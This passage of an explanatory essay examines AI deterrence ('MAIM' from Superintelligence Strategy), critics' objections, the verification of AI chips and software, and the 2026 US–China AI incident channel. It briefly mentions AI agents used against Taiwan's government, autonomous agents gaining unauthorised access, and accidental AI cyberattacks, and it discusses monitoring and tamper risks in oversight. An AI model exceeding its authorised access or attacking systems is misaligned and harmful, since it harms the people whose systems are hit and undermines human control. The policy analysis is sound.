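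Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to remain exposed to each other, which is almost the reverse of an observation firebreak. They suggest understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to missiles. Building a data centre deep underground can take three to five times as long as usual anyway. They advise AI companies to secure their secrets against rich terrorist groups but not against the best foreign intelligence services, partly because seriously trying to keep those services out would make sabotage more likely.

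Their other measures are meant to keep sabotage limited. States would discuss the escalation ladder openly so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. States would also build data centres far from cities, and prepare better cyberattacks so that they needn't use missiles.

That last measure could start a race of its own. One of the metrics in *Superintelligence Strategy* is the number of serious, still unknown software flaws that a state could use to disable a major AI project. A state that stockpiles such flaws leaves them unpatched in everyone else's systems too. The data centre's defenders would use AI to find and fix them, which would push the attackers to look for more.

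### What the critics say

In the guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold doubts that states can watch each other's AI development well enough for deterrence to work. They can see chips and data centres, but not the better algorithms and more efficient use of data that also drive progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised US policymakers in January 2025 because the Chinese company had built it with much less infrastructure than American developers were using. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies can report it. Rivals would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen US laboratories were developing leading models when Arnold wrote, some of them at several sites.

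False alarms and missed threats could both be dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance and sabotage it. Or it might not notice a new design until it was too late. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 50 large projects, only one of which is a real bid for dominance. If it recognises a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly suspects 5% of the ordinary projects, it can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

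Fear of missing a rival's breakthrough recreates Schelling's problem. A state that thinks its rival suspects it of being close to success may expect an attack and strike first. Espionage adds to the tension because a spy who can tell how far a project has progressed can often steal its methods too.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz focuses on whether anyone would believe the threat. He argues that MAIM requires every major power to take superintelligence seriously, to know that its rivals do too, and to expect them to risk a war over it. States have often failed to act in clearer cases, and North Korea built nuclear weapons, correctly assuming that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also doubts that limited sabotage would achieve much, since developers keep backups.

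Sabotage may be hard to sustain. If each successful attack delays a project by three months, a saboteur needs four a year to stop it advancing. Each attack may reveal how the saboteur got in, so the fifth or sixth could be much harder than the first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are analysing a situation, as strategists did with mutual assured destruction, rather than advocating the bombing of other countries' data centres. They accept that observation is a problem, but argue that the threat of sabotage lets states demand inspections, so states needn't rely on spies alone. They would also distinguish threatening projects from data centres that only serve consumers. They suggest that AI inspectors might help with scattered projects in the far future, when developers may need less computing power. Arnold points out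 that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

The paper's reply on inspections is the most useful of these, but it undercuts the claim that MAIM works by default. If states need inspections to avoid sabotaging the wrong project, they need the kind of negotiated agreement that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. The paper also says that a treaty without verification would be toothless, and most of the verification it proposes could support a treaty as well as it supports that threat.

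### Why software is harder to count than missiles

An arms inspector can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching someone delete a trained AI model doesn't confirm that it is gone, because they may have a copy on another disk.

AI agents are also harder to count than missiles. A limit of 100 agents has no clear meaning, because one program can start a thousand copies of itself for an hour and then shut them down. Inspectors also can't tell a model's purpose by looking at it, because the same model can repair one hospital's software and attack another hospital hours later.

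Software also changes too fast for inspection schedules designed for nuclear weapons. New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, or one about every 20 days. A missile silo changes little in that time, but a developer that updates its agents daily would release 19 new versions between visits.

States could verify the hardware instead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest licences that record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip, cameras that reveal tampering, and visits by enforcement officers. Chips could also report their own location. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a trusted station and a chip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because the reply can be delayed but not sped up. In practice the method would locate a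 chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Developers could also design chips to stop working unless they are regularly reauthorised, or to connect only to approved chips, which would make it harder to assemble a secret supercomputer.

These checks suit the training of the largest models, which needs huge numbers of chips in one place. They would do little about agents already in use. No plausible chip inspection would have detected the handful of agents used against Taiwan's government in July 2026.

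To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need something like an information barrier for code. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that examines a developer's code and commands on site and reports only whether the developer is keeping to the rules, an idea they call speculative. A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information, whereas a human inspector would remember any trade secrets they saw. The AI has the same weakness as the box with the green light, since the developer must trust it not to leak and the inspecting state must trust that nobody has tampered with it. It is also harder to test, because engineers can check a radiation detector against a known plutonium sample but have no equally simple standard for an AI that reads code.

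### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China started with something closer to the 1963 hotline. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

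ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested definitions of an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons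 should quickly reach both leaders.

A government can only pass on what it knows. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a company may not know about an incident while it is happening, as OpenAI didn't during the Hugging Face attack. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned anyone in time to stop the break-in. The channel would still have been useful afterwards, when Chinese officials might have been deciding whether the US government had ordered the attack.

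They would also need a reason to believe the explanation, because a state that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too. Logs from the agents could support an honest account, but a rival might also learn from them what the model can do and how its developer monitors it. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information. Any hotline would also be too slow to interrupt a flash war.

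Progress since September has been modest. On about 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

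On 20 November, after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. In China's account of the meeting, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

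Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the first version, a military network could not block an intruder's address without a person's approval. Under the second, an agent might be free to disrupt foreign servers repeatedly, as long as nobody considered the disruption major.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. Satellite images can't show whether a human made a decision. Each side could show the other a control room with an officer at every desk, then change a setting to let the system act without them. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
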